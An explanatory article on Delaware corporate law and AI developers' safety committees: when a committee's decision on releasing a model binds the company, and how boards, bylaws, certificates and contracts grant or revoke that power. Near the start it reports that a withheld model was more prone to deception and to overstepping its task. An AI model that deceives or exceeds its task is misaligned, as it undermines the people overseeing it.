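# Advisory and binding authority for safety committees under corporate fiduciary law

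## What does it mean for a safety committee's decision to bind a company?

A safety committee is a body inside or attached to a company that reviews the safety of the company's products or research. Its members may be directors, employees or outsiders. Some safety committees have advisory authority, which means that the company informs them and they make recommendations, but somebody else decides. Others have binding authority, which means that the company must follow their decision until someone lawfully undoes it. AI developers have set up such committees to review new models before release. A committee's name is a poor guide to its authority, which depends on corporate law and the company's own legal documents.

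The relevant law is mostly Delaware's. American courts settle disputes about a corporation's internal governance under the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) focuses on Delaware because it is a leading place of incorporation. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, is incorporated in Washington. But according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, every state has its own version of the basic rule.

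In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). Jain also said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task.

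Suppose a company has a model with similar results. Its three-member safety committee votes to hold the model back, but the chief executive, who has read the same results, considers the risk acceptable and wants to ship next week. Whose decision stands?

### Who decides by default

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. So by default, safety decisions belong to the board rather than to a safety committee or the chief executive. Stockholders elect directors and vote on some major transactions, but they have no right to run the business.

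In practice, boards leave most product decisions to officers. Delaware Code section 142 lets the bylaws or a board resolution set an officer's duties, so a chief executive's power to ship a model is delegated by the board. If the board has never said anything about the safety committee, the chief executive can probably ship over the committee's objection, because launching products is part of the delegated job. The committee's best option is then to persuade the directors to intervene by vote. Under section 141(b), a majority of directors is normally a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a motion. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can decide, unless the certificate or bylaws require more.

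*The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Directors must inform themselves properly before deciding, which is the duty of care, and must act in good faith and put the company's interest before their own, which is the duty of loyalty. Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to try to have a working reporting system and to respond to its warnings. Officers also owe duties of care and loyalty. In a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, directors must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

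A judge will not necessarily decide whether the model was safe enough, because under the business judgment rule a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. A plaintiff who cannot rebut that presumption loses, even if the decision turned out badly. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces the presumption to section 141(a), which gives these decisions to boards, so judges are reluctant to override them. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees. Directors who follow their safety committee can therefore cite its report, though they may also be protected if they reject the report and rely in good faith on contrary advice from management.

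Section 102(b)(7) allows a company to put an exculpation clause in its certificate, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Since 2022 the clause may also cover certain senior officers. It cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. Officers can still owe damages in derivative suits, where a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The clause removes only money damages, so a court can still order a company to stop the conduct at issue.

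If the board in the example sides with the chief executive and the model causes harm, a stockholder may sue the directors. If the directors read the committee's report, questioned management and had no personal stake in the launch, the business judgment rule would most likely defeat the claim. If they hardly glanced at the report, they may have been grossly negligent, but an exculpation clause would usually spare them from paying damages. To overcome that clause, the stockholder would need to show disloyalty or bad faith, which is much harder. The same rules protect a board that holds back a profitable model out of caution. Fear of liability therefore gives a safety committee only modest leverage over directors, and a committee that wants more needs its power set out in writing.

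### Which document prevails

Whether a safety committee's decision binds a Delaware company depends heavily on which document gives the committee its authority. The texts that govern the company are ranked, and when two conflict, the higher one controls.

| Text, from highest to lowest | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Statute | The Delaware legislature |
| Certificate of incorporation | Normally the board and the stockholders together, by a filing with the state |
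| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the board too if the certificate allows it |
| Board resolution | The board, normally by simple majority |
| Company policy | Whoever issued it, usually management, unless the board steps in |

Suppose the company in the example has a published policy that no model ships without the committee's approval. The board can override that policy by resolution. If the approval requirement is in the bylaws, the directors must first amend the bylaws, assuming they have the power to. If it is in the certificate, they will normally also need stockholder approval to amend it.

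OpenAI's policies show how quickly the lowest layer can change. In February 2025, the company wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safety measures. Two months later, a revised version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, replaced that threshold with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This may well be a better test, but it leaves more to judgment. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure as release decisions, in which staff make a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The officer whom the policy is supposed to restrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the board intervenes.

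Outside law can stiffen a policy. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to comply with it, and the company uses OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, for that purpose. Under that document OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A state official could try to hold the company to that promise. This would not turn the safety staff into decision-makers, however, since the document gives them a role in recommending and leaves the existing internal procedure in place. (For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have the oversight role, and they answer to Irish company law.)

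Contracts bind the company separately from this hierarchy, and the other party can sue if the company breaks one. An investor might, for example, negotiate a contract that bars the company from releasing certain models without the investor's consent. The board would keep its general power to manage the company, but if it used that power in a way that breached the contract, a court could award damages against the company or issue an injunction.

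The law limits how much power a contract can take away from a board. In a 2024 opinion on the investment bank Moelis & Company, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a conflict between market practice in such contracts and section 141(a), and concluded, "A court must uphold the law, so the statute prevails." Another Chancery opinion concerned a founder's right to approve major transactions in advance. The court thought that such a term "could well be valid in a commercial agreement", but found that it violated section 141(a) in an agreement about how to govern the company. The legislature loosened the rule for agreements with stockholders later in 2024, so neither opinion is a reliable guide to the current limits. The distinction between commercial and governance agreements is still useful, because a promise to a customer about one product looks quite different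 from a standing veto over the board.

### Five degrees of authority

A scale with five degrees of authority is better for comparing real committees than the labels "advisory" and "binding", which are too coarse. The disputed model serves as the test case for each degree.

1. **The committee receives information.** It sees the test results and can ask questions. Its vote against release has no formal effect.
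2. **The committee recommends.** The company has a procedure for hearing its view, and the chief executive can lawfully ship after rejecting it.
3. **The committee decides unless the board overrules it.** The chief executive must hold the model back. A simple majority of directors can release it the next day.
4. **The committee decides and only a special procedure can overrule it.** The bylaws might demand the votes of four-fifths of the directors, or the certificate might protect the committee's power until the stockholders agree to amend it.
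5. **The committee decides and an outsider can enforce the decision.** Someone who does not depend on the board, such as an investor with an approval right, can ask a court to stop the release.

Binding authority begins at the third degree, where the committee's decision binds management but not the board. Public statements about safety committees tend to be vague on this point. "The committee can delay a release" is true at the third, fourth and fifth degrees, and the difference matters only when a majority of the board wants to go ahead with the release.

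Enforcing a decision is a separate problem from preventing its reversal. If the committee has real power to decide and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the board can dismiss the chief executive. But if most directors privately welcomed the launch, they may do nothing, and a stockholder's lawsuit could come long after the model is in use. An outsider with a well-drafted right to an injunction helps here. But if the contract only obliges the company to respect whatever the committee decides, and the board can replace the committee's members by simple majority, the outsider may end up enforcing the decision of a new committee that favors the launch. So the fifth degree is stronger than the fourth only when the decision is hard to undo.

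### Three kinds of body

A committee's membership largely determines how binding its decisions can be. Staff committees have weaker authority because their members work for the people they are supposed to check.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a staff group of company leaders from different departments. According to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the group receives a report on what a model can do and, where safeguards are needed, another on those safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions for release. The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

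Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decision. On the five-degree scale, the group only recommends, with the small exception that it approves the descriptions of possible harm that staff use to assess a model. Its work may still have influence in other ways. The company documents the group's reasoning, so there is a record if the chief executive overrides it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information.

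That was still the arrangement on paper in the autumn of 2026, though OpenAI had begun to revise it. OpenAI's May 2026 document refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on deployment. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

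Management can also reorganize the staff behind the process. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, the board's default powers would allow management to make such a change without asking the advisory group.

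Committees of directors have a firmer legal basis for binding a company. Section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware Code lets a board form a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all of the board's powers, but not, for instance, the power to change the bylaws. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the obvious example. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee has the authority to delay a release "along with the full board". It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists the ability to require risk mitigation among the committee's powers.

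Outside bodies vary the most in how much authority they have. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the legal power to elect directors. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would set up the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory body, to bring security practitioners into closer contact with its teams (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). People who are not directors cannot form a board committee under section 141(c)(2), so any power they have to bind the company must come from somewhere else, usually the certificate of incorporation, a class of shares or a contract.

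## Can a board hand a committee the final say, and can it take it back?

A Delaware board can give a committee of directors the final say over whether a model ships. By default, the board can take that power back by an ordinary majority vote, even on the same day. A committee that wants to keep its power against the board's wishes needs protection in the bylaws or the certificate of incorporation, and even that protection is incomplete.

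### What a committee of directors may decide

Under section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware Code, a committee of directors can exercise "all the powers and authority of the board" in managing the company, but only to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws provide. If a resolution sets up a safety committee to "review" new models, the committee can only review them. If the resolution instead grants the board's authority to approve or refuse releases, the chief executive has to obey the committee's decisions on releases as he or she would obey the board's.

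Under the statute, no committee can change the bylaws. Nor can a committee approve, or recommend to stockholders, anything that the corporation statute expressly requires stockholders to vote on, apart from the election or removal of directors. This second ban covers mergers and changes to the certificate but not product releases, so a board can delegate the release decision in full. However broad its mandate, a safety committee cannot write its own protections into the bylaws.

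(Companies that date from before July 1996 follow an older rule unless they opt out of it. It requires a majority of the whole board to create a committee. OpenAI and Anthropic are both much younger than that.)

By default, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Two members of the three-member committee in the example can therefore meet without the third, but both must then agree for the committee to act. Unless the certificate, the bylaws or the board's resolution prevents it, the committee can also delegate any or all of its powers to a subcommittee, even one with a single member, so a mandate that doesn't rule this out could let one person decide whether to release a frontier model.

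Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute shields certain deals between a company and its controlling stockholder from lawsuits if, among other conditions, the board has expressly given a committee the authority to negotiate the deal "and to reject" it. A committee that could only make recommendations would not qualify. The controlling stockholder therefore has a reason to leave the committee's power in place, because revoking it would forfeit the protection. The statute offers no comparable benefit to a company that lets a safety committee refuse a release.

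### Panels with outside members

AI companies may want a safety panel to include people who are not directors, such as security researchers or their own technical staff. In Delaware, only directors can sit on a board committee, so such a panel cannot be one. A testing organization cannot sit on a committee either, because a director must be a natural person, but one of its employees could join the board and then the committee. Other states are a little looser. Minnesota Statutes' *302A.241 Committees* allows independent people from outside the board to sit on a special litigation committee, which decides whether the company pursues a legal claim. Most other Minnesota committees remain under the board's "direction and control".

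A Delaware panel with outside members can still have authority over management. Since the board sets the officers' duties, it could resolve that the chief executive has no authority to release a model without the panel's written approval. The panel would then act as the company's agent, using power the board had lent it, and a chief executive who released a model without its approval would exceed their authority. But the directors could still approve the release themselves, so the panel reaches only the third degree on the five-degree scale.

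A court may strike down a board's promise to follow the panel's verdict. In his *Moelis* opinion, Laster discusses *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1950s case about six stockholders who together chose eight directors, a majority of the board. The stockholders agreed that the eight would vote as a bloc. If seven agreed on a position, all eight had to vote for it; otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. Chancellor Seitz struck down the arrangement because it deprived directors "in a very substantial way" of their duty to use their own judgment. A safety panel that decides how directors vote on a release looks a lot like that arbitrator.

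The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in January 2026 on procedural grounds. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the justices held that the terms at issue were at most voidable, and that the stockholder had sued too late. They did not decide what section 141(a) allows, so the reversal does not affect *Abercrombie* and similar cases.

### When delegation becomes abdication

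Directors can delegate a great deal without giving up their role. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), which concerned James Donald, chief executive of the telecommunications equipment maker DSC Communications. His 1990 contract made him responsible for the company's "general management". If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, and the board did not correct this, he could treat himself as dismissed without cause. The company would then owe him his salary, which exceeded $650,000 in 1992, for up to six and a half more years, plus annual bonuses and lifetime medical benefits.

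A stockholder, C.L. Grimes, argued that the board had given Donald its own responsibilities. The court upheld the dismissal of his complaint. The contract did not formally stop the directors from overruling Donald or firing him. It made doing so expensive, but Grimes had not alleged enough to show that the expense would prevent them from doing it. The justices treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment like any other. They noted that every commitment limits a board's later choices, just as a company that decides to make bricks is less free to make bottles.

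After *Grimes*, a delegation may be invalid if it legally prevents the directors from acting or makes acting so costly that they realistically can't. A board that lets a committee of directors refuse releases, and keeps the power to change the committee's mandate, should pass this test easily. The statute expressly allows such a committee, and its members owe the company fiduciary duties. A resolution that gave an outside panel permanent and exclusive control over releases would probably fail. Laster quotes a longstanding rule that directors may not delegate duties "at the heart of the management of the corporation". The decision to release a flagship model may well be such a duty at a company whose business depends on its models, but a decision about a minor phone app feature clearly is not.

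Donald's contract also suggests a way to make a reversal costly without forbidding it. A company could promise its head of safety a large severance payment if the board overrides his or her refusal to release a model. The company would need a business reason for the promise, perhaps that a good candidate would not otherwise take the job. A payment so large that the board could not realistically override the refusal would bring the abdication problem back.

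The court in *Grimes* held that a stockholder can bring an abdication claim directly, in his or her own name, instead of through a derivative suit. An investor who wants the model shipped could therefore ask a judge to declare a safety committee's mandate invalid without first asking the board to act.

### What directors gain from a committee's report

Directors have reason to want a report even from a committee that only advises, because the report gives them the protection of section 141(e). The Delaware Code extends that protection to reports from outsiders, such as a testing group, if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the outsider's professional or expert competence and the company chose the outsider with reasonable care. A report from a panel of biologists would protect directors well on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but very little on whether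 the company can afford a three-month delay. If the chief executive filled the panel with friends, its report may not protect the directors at all.

Section 141(e) protects directors and members of board committees, but not officers. A chief executive who releases a model in reliance on a favorable report therefore cannot use the section to defend what he or she did as an officer.

In the example, the committee has reported against release, so directors who want to ship need a supporting report signed by someone else. If neither the head of engineering nor any credible outside tester will sign one, the directors would have to ship without the statutory protection. This is probably the most useful leverage an advisory committee has. The leverage is limited because management can often find a more agreeable expert, and because the business judgment rule may protect informed directors even without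 a supporting report. But directors who seek a second opinion only because they disliked the first will find it harder to show that they relied on the second in good faith.

### Taking the power back

Section 141(c)(2) has no express rule on dissolving a committee, but under Delaware's ordinary rules on board action, a board that creates a committee by resolution can pass another resolution to dissolve it, narrow its mandate or replace its members. Some other states are more explicit. Under *Section 311* (2019) of the California Corporations Code, committee members "serve at the pleasure of the board". The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Section 21.416 — Committees of Board of Directors* lets the board remove a member when it considers that best for the company, and provides that a seat on a committee creates no contract rights.

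A majority of the directors at a valid meeting can normally take back the committee's authority. The committee's members can vote on the question, but on a board of nine with everyone present, a three-member committee would need two other directors to block the change.

The least visible way for a board to take back control is to replace the committee's members. The board can leave the mandate unchanged and appoint two people who favor the launch, and the company can still truthfully tell the public that the committee has the power to stop a release. The board can remove someone from the committee this way, but it normally cannot remove that person as a director, because section 141(k) gives that power to the stockholders.

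A board may also have to revoke a committee's power before it can overrule the committee. In *Rowan v. Infinity Q* (2022), as summarized by the Delaware law firm Morris James, a board with conflicts of interest had delegated authority over derivative claims to a special litigation committee. The court reasoned that a board that delegates all of its authority over such claims may no longer be able to ask a judge to dismiss them, depending on the terms and the sequence of events. By analogy, if a mandate gives a safety committee exclusive authority over releases, the directors may need to amend it before they approve one. That takes only one more vote, but the minutes would show that the directors removed the committee's authority so they could approve the release, and a stockholder who later sued over the launch would want those minutes.

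The directors may not have to give the committee much warning. Older Delaware cases suggested that a board must give advance notice to a chief executive with a board seat who could use governance rights to block his own removal. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery rejected any categorical duty to give such a director enough notice to preempt the board, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The chair of a safety committee would probably have no stronger right to advance notice, provided the board followed the notice rules in its bylaws.

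The same decision helps a safety committee that has the board's support. Arthur Demoulas ran his family's supermarket company, and ran it well. Laster found that the directors acted in good faith when they suspended and then dismissed him, partly because he had long resisted board oversight, and that the business judgment rule protected them. So a board can dismiss a commercially successful chief executive who defies its safety committee, and a court is unlikely to second-guess the dismissal.

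Calling a committee's power "irrevocable" in a board resolution is unlikely to add much. The trustees of one Delaware nonstock corporation made a similar commitment in 1972, binding themselves and their successors to keep a board of four and to fill vacancies in a set way. Four years later, three of them voted to rescind the agreement, and in *Chapin*, which Laster also discusses, the court held that the agreement was invalid. In *Quickturn*, the Delaware Supreme Court later struck down a takeover defense that restricted a newly elected board for just six months, because a limit like that belongs in the certificate.

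### When a controlling stockholder abolished a committee

Stockholders can abolish a committee too. Conrad Black held 72.8% of the votes in Hollinger International, a newspaper company, through a holding company that owned 30.3% of Hollinger's equity. In 2003 the directors began to investigate payments of more than $70 million to Black and other executives. That November, Black agreed to resign as chief executive and lead a search for a deal, such as a sale of the company, that would benefit all stockholders. Instead he secretly negotiated to sell his holding company to the Barclay brothers, who wanted Hollinger's *Daily Telegraph*.

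On 20 January 2004 the board formed a Corporate Review Committee of every director except Black, his wife and one ally. It had broad authority to act for the company, including to sue and to adopt a poison pill, a defense that deters a buyer by threatening to dilute its stake. Black responded by using his votes to rewrite the bylaws. The new bylaws dissolved the committee and required directors to agree unanimously on major decisions, which gave Black a veto. The committee kept meeting anyway and adopted a poison pill on 25 January.

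In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered the legality of the bylaws separately from their fairness. On legality, Vice Chancellor Strine rejected the company's argument that only directors could abolish a committee that directors had created. Section 109 gives stockholders a broad right to adopt bylaws, and section 141(c)(2) limits a committee's power to what a board resolution or the bylaws provide. Bylaws outrank resolutions, so stockholders can use a bylaw to remove what the board granted by resolution. Strine also relied on *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court had upheld bylaws that required every director to attend and agree before the board could act.

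Black lost on fairness, under the established Delaware principle that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Strine found that Black had changed the bylaws to stop the independent directors from protecting the company against his own breaches of contract and loyalty. The changes therefore had no effect, so the committee had never ceased to exist and its poison pill remained valid. The majority stockholder in *Frantz* had imposed similarly severe bylaws, but it had committed no wrong and was trying to avoid the dilution of its stake.

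The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005) but took no position on statements that were not essential to it. A lawyer could argue that Strine's reading of the statute was not essential, because the bylaws were also invalid on equitable grounds. But his reading closely follows the wording of section 141(c)(2), and a safety committee would be unwise to count on a different one.

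*Hollinger* gives a safety committee little protection. Black had misled his fellow directors and broken a contract he had just signed. A stockholder or board that openly abolishes a safety committee because it honestly thinks the committee is too cautious has done nothing comparable. The committee's supporters would have a stronger case if the directors had dissolved it to hide bad test results, or if a director with a personal stake in the launch had engineered the vote.

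### Protecting a committee from its own board

Putting the committee in the bylaws is only a modest improvement. If the certificate lets the directors amend the bylaws, a simple majority may be enough, so the bylaws should also raise the number of votes required. Section 141(b) allows this, and under *Frantz* the bylaws can even require unanimity. A company could require eight of its nine directors to agree before the board overrules the safety committee. The same threshold has to apply to amending that bylaw, or five directors could repeal it and overrule the committee the same day.

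A bylaw of this kind is more likely to be valid if it regulates how the board decides without dictating the decision. The Court of Chancery drew that distinction when it struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, according to a note on *Gorman v. Salamone* by the law firm Hodgson Russ. A requirement of eight votes is procedural, but a bylaw that banned the release of any model above a certain risk score would be much more doubtful.

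Scholars disagree about whether stockholders can use bylaws to limit what the board may do. *Bylaw Governance* (2015) argues that they can rule out some board actions this way, but concedes that the Delaware courts have not set out a coherent framework. Alexander and Honaker, in *Power to the Franchise or the Fiduciaries?*, object that such bylaws let a faction of stockholders, who owe no fiduciary duties to the others, stop the directors from managing the company for everyone.

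A safety committee can mostly avoid this argument by using only voting rules, and courts have tolerated strict ones. In the Delaware Courts opinion on a founder's approval rights, a later agreement required the founder to consent to an action if all eight independent directors met and unanimously favored it. The court classed this mechanism as procedural, even though any one of those directors could prevent the founder from having to consent.

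Timing and motive also matter. In *Chesapeake v. Shore*, the Court of Chancery struck down a supermajority bylaw that an insider-dominated board had adopted to resist a takeover bid, because the directors could not justify it. A safety bylaw will be easier to defend if the company adopts it when no one is contesting control.

None of this stops a majority of stockholders from removing the directors who sit on the committee. According to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, the 2017 ruling in *Frechter v. Zier* held that a bylaw cannot require a supermajority of stockholders to remove a director, because section 141(k) gives that power to a simple majority. Staggered terms protect directors more. If directors serve in classes whose terms end in different years, stockholders can remove them only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

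Section 141(d) offers a stronger device by letting the certificate give particular directors more votes than the others. Quorums and majorities are then based on votes instead of the number of directors. Suppose each of the three committee members in the example has two votes, and each of the other six directors has one. The board has twelve votes, so a quorum is seven. If all six of the other directors attend and vote to dissolve the committee, the result depends on how many committee members attend and vote against them.

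| Committee members present | Votes present | Votes needed to dissolve | Votes to dissolve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | No quorum | 6 | The board cannot act |
| One | 8 | 5 | 6 | The committee is dissolved |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 6 | The committee is dissolved |
| Three | 12 | 7 | 6 | The committee survives |

With two votes each, the committee's members can protect it only if they all attend board meetings or all stay away. With three votes each, they hold nine of the board's fifteen votes, so they can meet and pass resolutions without the other directors. The wording of section 141(d) suggests that a certificate can limit the extra votes to certain matters. A certificate that does so should apply them to the committee's mandate and membership as well as to releases, or the other directors could dissolve the committee by an ordinary majority.

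The extra votes belong to whoever holds the seats that carry them. If ordinary stockholders choose who fills those seats, they can elect people who favor the launch, and the new directors may then use the extra votes to approve it.

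## Can a founding document or a contract bind the board to a safety veto?

A certificate of incorporation can give someone a binding veto over the board's decisions to release models. A contract can do the same, but whether a court would uphold it depends largely on who holds the veto. Since August 2024, a Delaware company has been able to promise a stockholder a veto over almost any business decision. The same promise to a panel that owns no shares is much easier to challenge in court. An insurer's or lender's veto is easier to defend than the panel's because it protects an ordinary commercial deal.

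### What the certificate can grant

Section 141(a) gives the board its powers by default but lets the certificate of incorporation assign the board's powers and duties to "such person or persons" as it names, who need not be directors. A certificate could therefore bar the company from releasing certain models without the approval of a named panel of outside scientists.

In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a certificate provision that let a company's general counsel break deadlocks on the board. The provision did not violate the rule against abdication, because the stockholders themselves had made the delegation through the certificate.

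The certificate can also attach a veto to a class of shares. As Laster pointed out in *Moelis*, the class can consist of a single "golden share", which need not change anyone else's economic stake. The terms of new preferred stock become part of the certificate once the company files them. If the certificate already lets the board issue preferred stock on terms of its own choosing, the directors can create the golden share without another stockholder vote. (Anthropic's trust gets its power to elect directors from a special class, the Class T shares.)

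A share is better suited to blocking an action than to compelling one. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) doubted that special stock could carry a promise that the board will do something. A safety organization's golden share could therefore block the release of an untested model, but a duty to run the tests should go in a separate provision of the certificate.

The certificate cannot override the mandatory parts of the corporation statute. Courts have refused to let certificates give directors permanent tenure, or limit the right to inspect company records to stockholders with at least 25% of the stock. A veto over product releases conflicts with no comparable rule. In *Dollens*, Laster concluded that the Delaware Supreme Court had implicitly rejected some lawyers' earlier argument that certain "core" duties of directors were beyond the certificate's reach. He pointed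 to the court's January 2026 decision, which accepted that a certificate could make mergers and the hiring of senior officers subject to one stockholder's prior approval. He inferred the rejection partly from arguments the justices did not adopt, so a later court could narrow it. Still, if a certificate can restrict a board's power over mergers, it can very probably restrict its power over product releases.

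No certificate of incorporation is permanent, because even without an amendment, a merger can replace it or the legislature can change the statute that governs it. But the certificate can require the consent of a particular class of shares for any amendment or merger, and it can also require a supermajority or even a unanimous vote.

### Why a board cannot simply promise

Directors have much less freedom to give up their own judgment by contract. *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) concerned an agreement among stockholders that let an arbitrator settle how eight directors would vote. One of the eight, Ralph Davies, had signed it as a stockholder and so had promised his own vote in the boardroom, which Chancellor Seitz called "clearly illegal". The other directors had made no such promise, but the stockholders who chose them had agreed to remove any director who did not vote as the agreement required.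 Seitz held that this threat was also invalid because it tended to limit the directors' freedom "in a substantial way". An agreement among investors to remove any director who defied a safety panel would face the same objection.

A court can invalidate even a narrow, temporary restriction on a board. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the court struck down a provision that barred a newly elected board, for six months, from withdrawing the company's poison pill to complete a deal with a hostile bidder. The provision limited the board only on a possible sale of the company, but the court considered such a sale fundamentally important to stockholders. If an AI company's value rests on its next model, a court could take a similar view of a promise never to release that model without someone's consent.

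Courts have also objected to contracts that give an outsider the final decision. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board let an appraiser fix the price for a share issue, within a floor and a ceiling. The court held that the directors had to set the price themselves. In *Bally's* (1997), the owner of a casino could not end a management contract unless a lawyer first advised that keeping it would violate the directors' duties. The court allowed a stockholder's challenge to proceed because the lawyer, not the board, would decide whether the contract could end. The legislature has since let boards rely on an outsider's determination when they set the price of a merger or a share issue, but it has made no such exception for product releases.

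A company can use these rules to escape its own promises. When News Corporation moved its incorporation from Australia to Delaware, its board had a policy of not keeping a poison pill for more than a year without a stockholder vote. The board later extended one without a vote and argued that section 141(a) prevented the policy from binding it. In *UniSuper* (2005), the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the stockholders' claim. An AI company that won a vote on a restructuring by promising a strong safety committee might face a similar claim if it broke that promise. But in 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court undercut part of the reasoning in *UniSuper* when it held that a stockholder vote does not cure an improper limit on the board.

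### The line between governance and commerce

After *Grimes*, a board can make ordinary business commitments that limit its later choices. In *Moelis*, the Court of Chancery had to explain how these commitments differ from the promises that section 141(a) forbids.

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required his written approval before the board could take eighteen kinds of action. They included:

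- borrowing more than $20 million
- adopting the annual budget
- appointing or removing senior officers
- paying most dividends
- settling an important lawsuit
- changing the company's name

He could also name a majority of the directors and a proportionate share of every committee. By the time of the ruling, he owned about 6.5% of the equity but still held 40.4% of the votes.

A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. The company argued that no court could distinguish this agreement from a supply contract or a loan, so striking it down would endanger those contracts too. In February 2024, Laster answered that judges routinely classify borderline cases. As he read the precedents, a court first asks whether a term belongs to the company's internal governance. If it does, the court applies the *Abercrombie* test, which asks whether the term substantially limits the directors' judgment.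 If it doesn't, section 141(a) does not bar the term. He listed seven features that help with the classification, none of them decisive.

| Feature | Commercial contract | Governance arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The general power to make contracts | Often a specific section of the corporation statute |
| Other party | A supplier, customer or lender | A director, officer or stockholder |
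| Subject of the disputed term | Dealings with the other party | How insiders may authorize the company to act |
| Exchange | A clear trade of goods, services or credit | Little apart from control rights |
| Role of the restriction | It protects the trade | It is the purpose of the agreement |
| Usual remedy | Damages | A court order |
| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Indefinite, or hard for the company to end |

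The Moelis agreement was clearly a governance arrangement. Laster held that its eighteen approval rights together went too far, because with them in place "the Board is not really a board". He did not decide whether any one of them would have been valid alone, so the ruling left open whether a contract could give a stockholder a single veto over model releases. He also struck down the guaranteed committee seats, so under that ruling an investor could not have bargained for seats on a safety committee.

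Whether a promise is enforceable also depends on its wording. Delaware courts have consistently rejected governance terms that specify what "the board" shall or shall not do. A term that binds "the company" is more likely to be upheld, but it can also fail if the matter requires a board decision.

### What section 122(18) changed

The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and covers older contracts, but not lawsuits that were already pending. The section's opening words, "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", mean that the board's general power to manage the company no longer defeats a contract that meets the section's conditions.

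The counterparty must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner of stock, and must sign in that capacity. The section sets no minimum holding, so a single share could be enough under its wording.

The consideration, meaning what the company gets in return, can be small, but the company must receive something. The board sets the minimum, which may consist of the stockholder's agreement to do something or refrain from doing it. According to the bill's official synopsis, section 122(18) would not have saved the term in *Quickturn*, because that company received nothing in exchange for it. For the same reason, the section does not support a safety veto that a board simply announces.

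The company may promise not to take a specified action, to take it only with someone's approval, or to ensure that it or someone else acts in a certain way. The approval may come from "one or more persons or bodies", and the statute's examples of such persons or bodies are not exhaustive. An investor could therefore sign a contract that bars the company from releasing a model until an outside safety panel approves, even if the panel owns no shares.

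The limits on such contracts come mainly from the company's certificate of incorporation. A promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the certificate, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a certificate. The statute makes an exception for terms about where and how the parties resolve disputes. A promise does not conflict with the certificate merely because the certificate repeats the board's general authority. But a certificate can deny the company the power to make such contracts, or particular types of them.

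The section places no personal obligations on directors. It authorizes remedies only against the company, so a contract that makes directors parties or punishes them for their votes must still satisfy *Abercrombie*. The section makes it easier to give an investor a veto over a launch, but contracts that empower officers or agents to act for the company, including any that hand the management of safety to an outside contractor, remain subject to section 141(a) and to cases such as *Grimes*.

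### The reversal of January 2026

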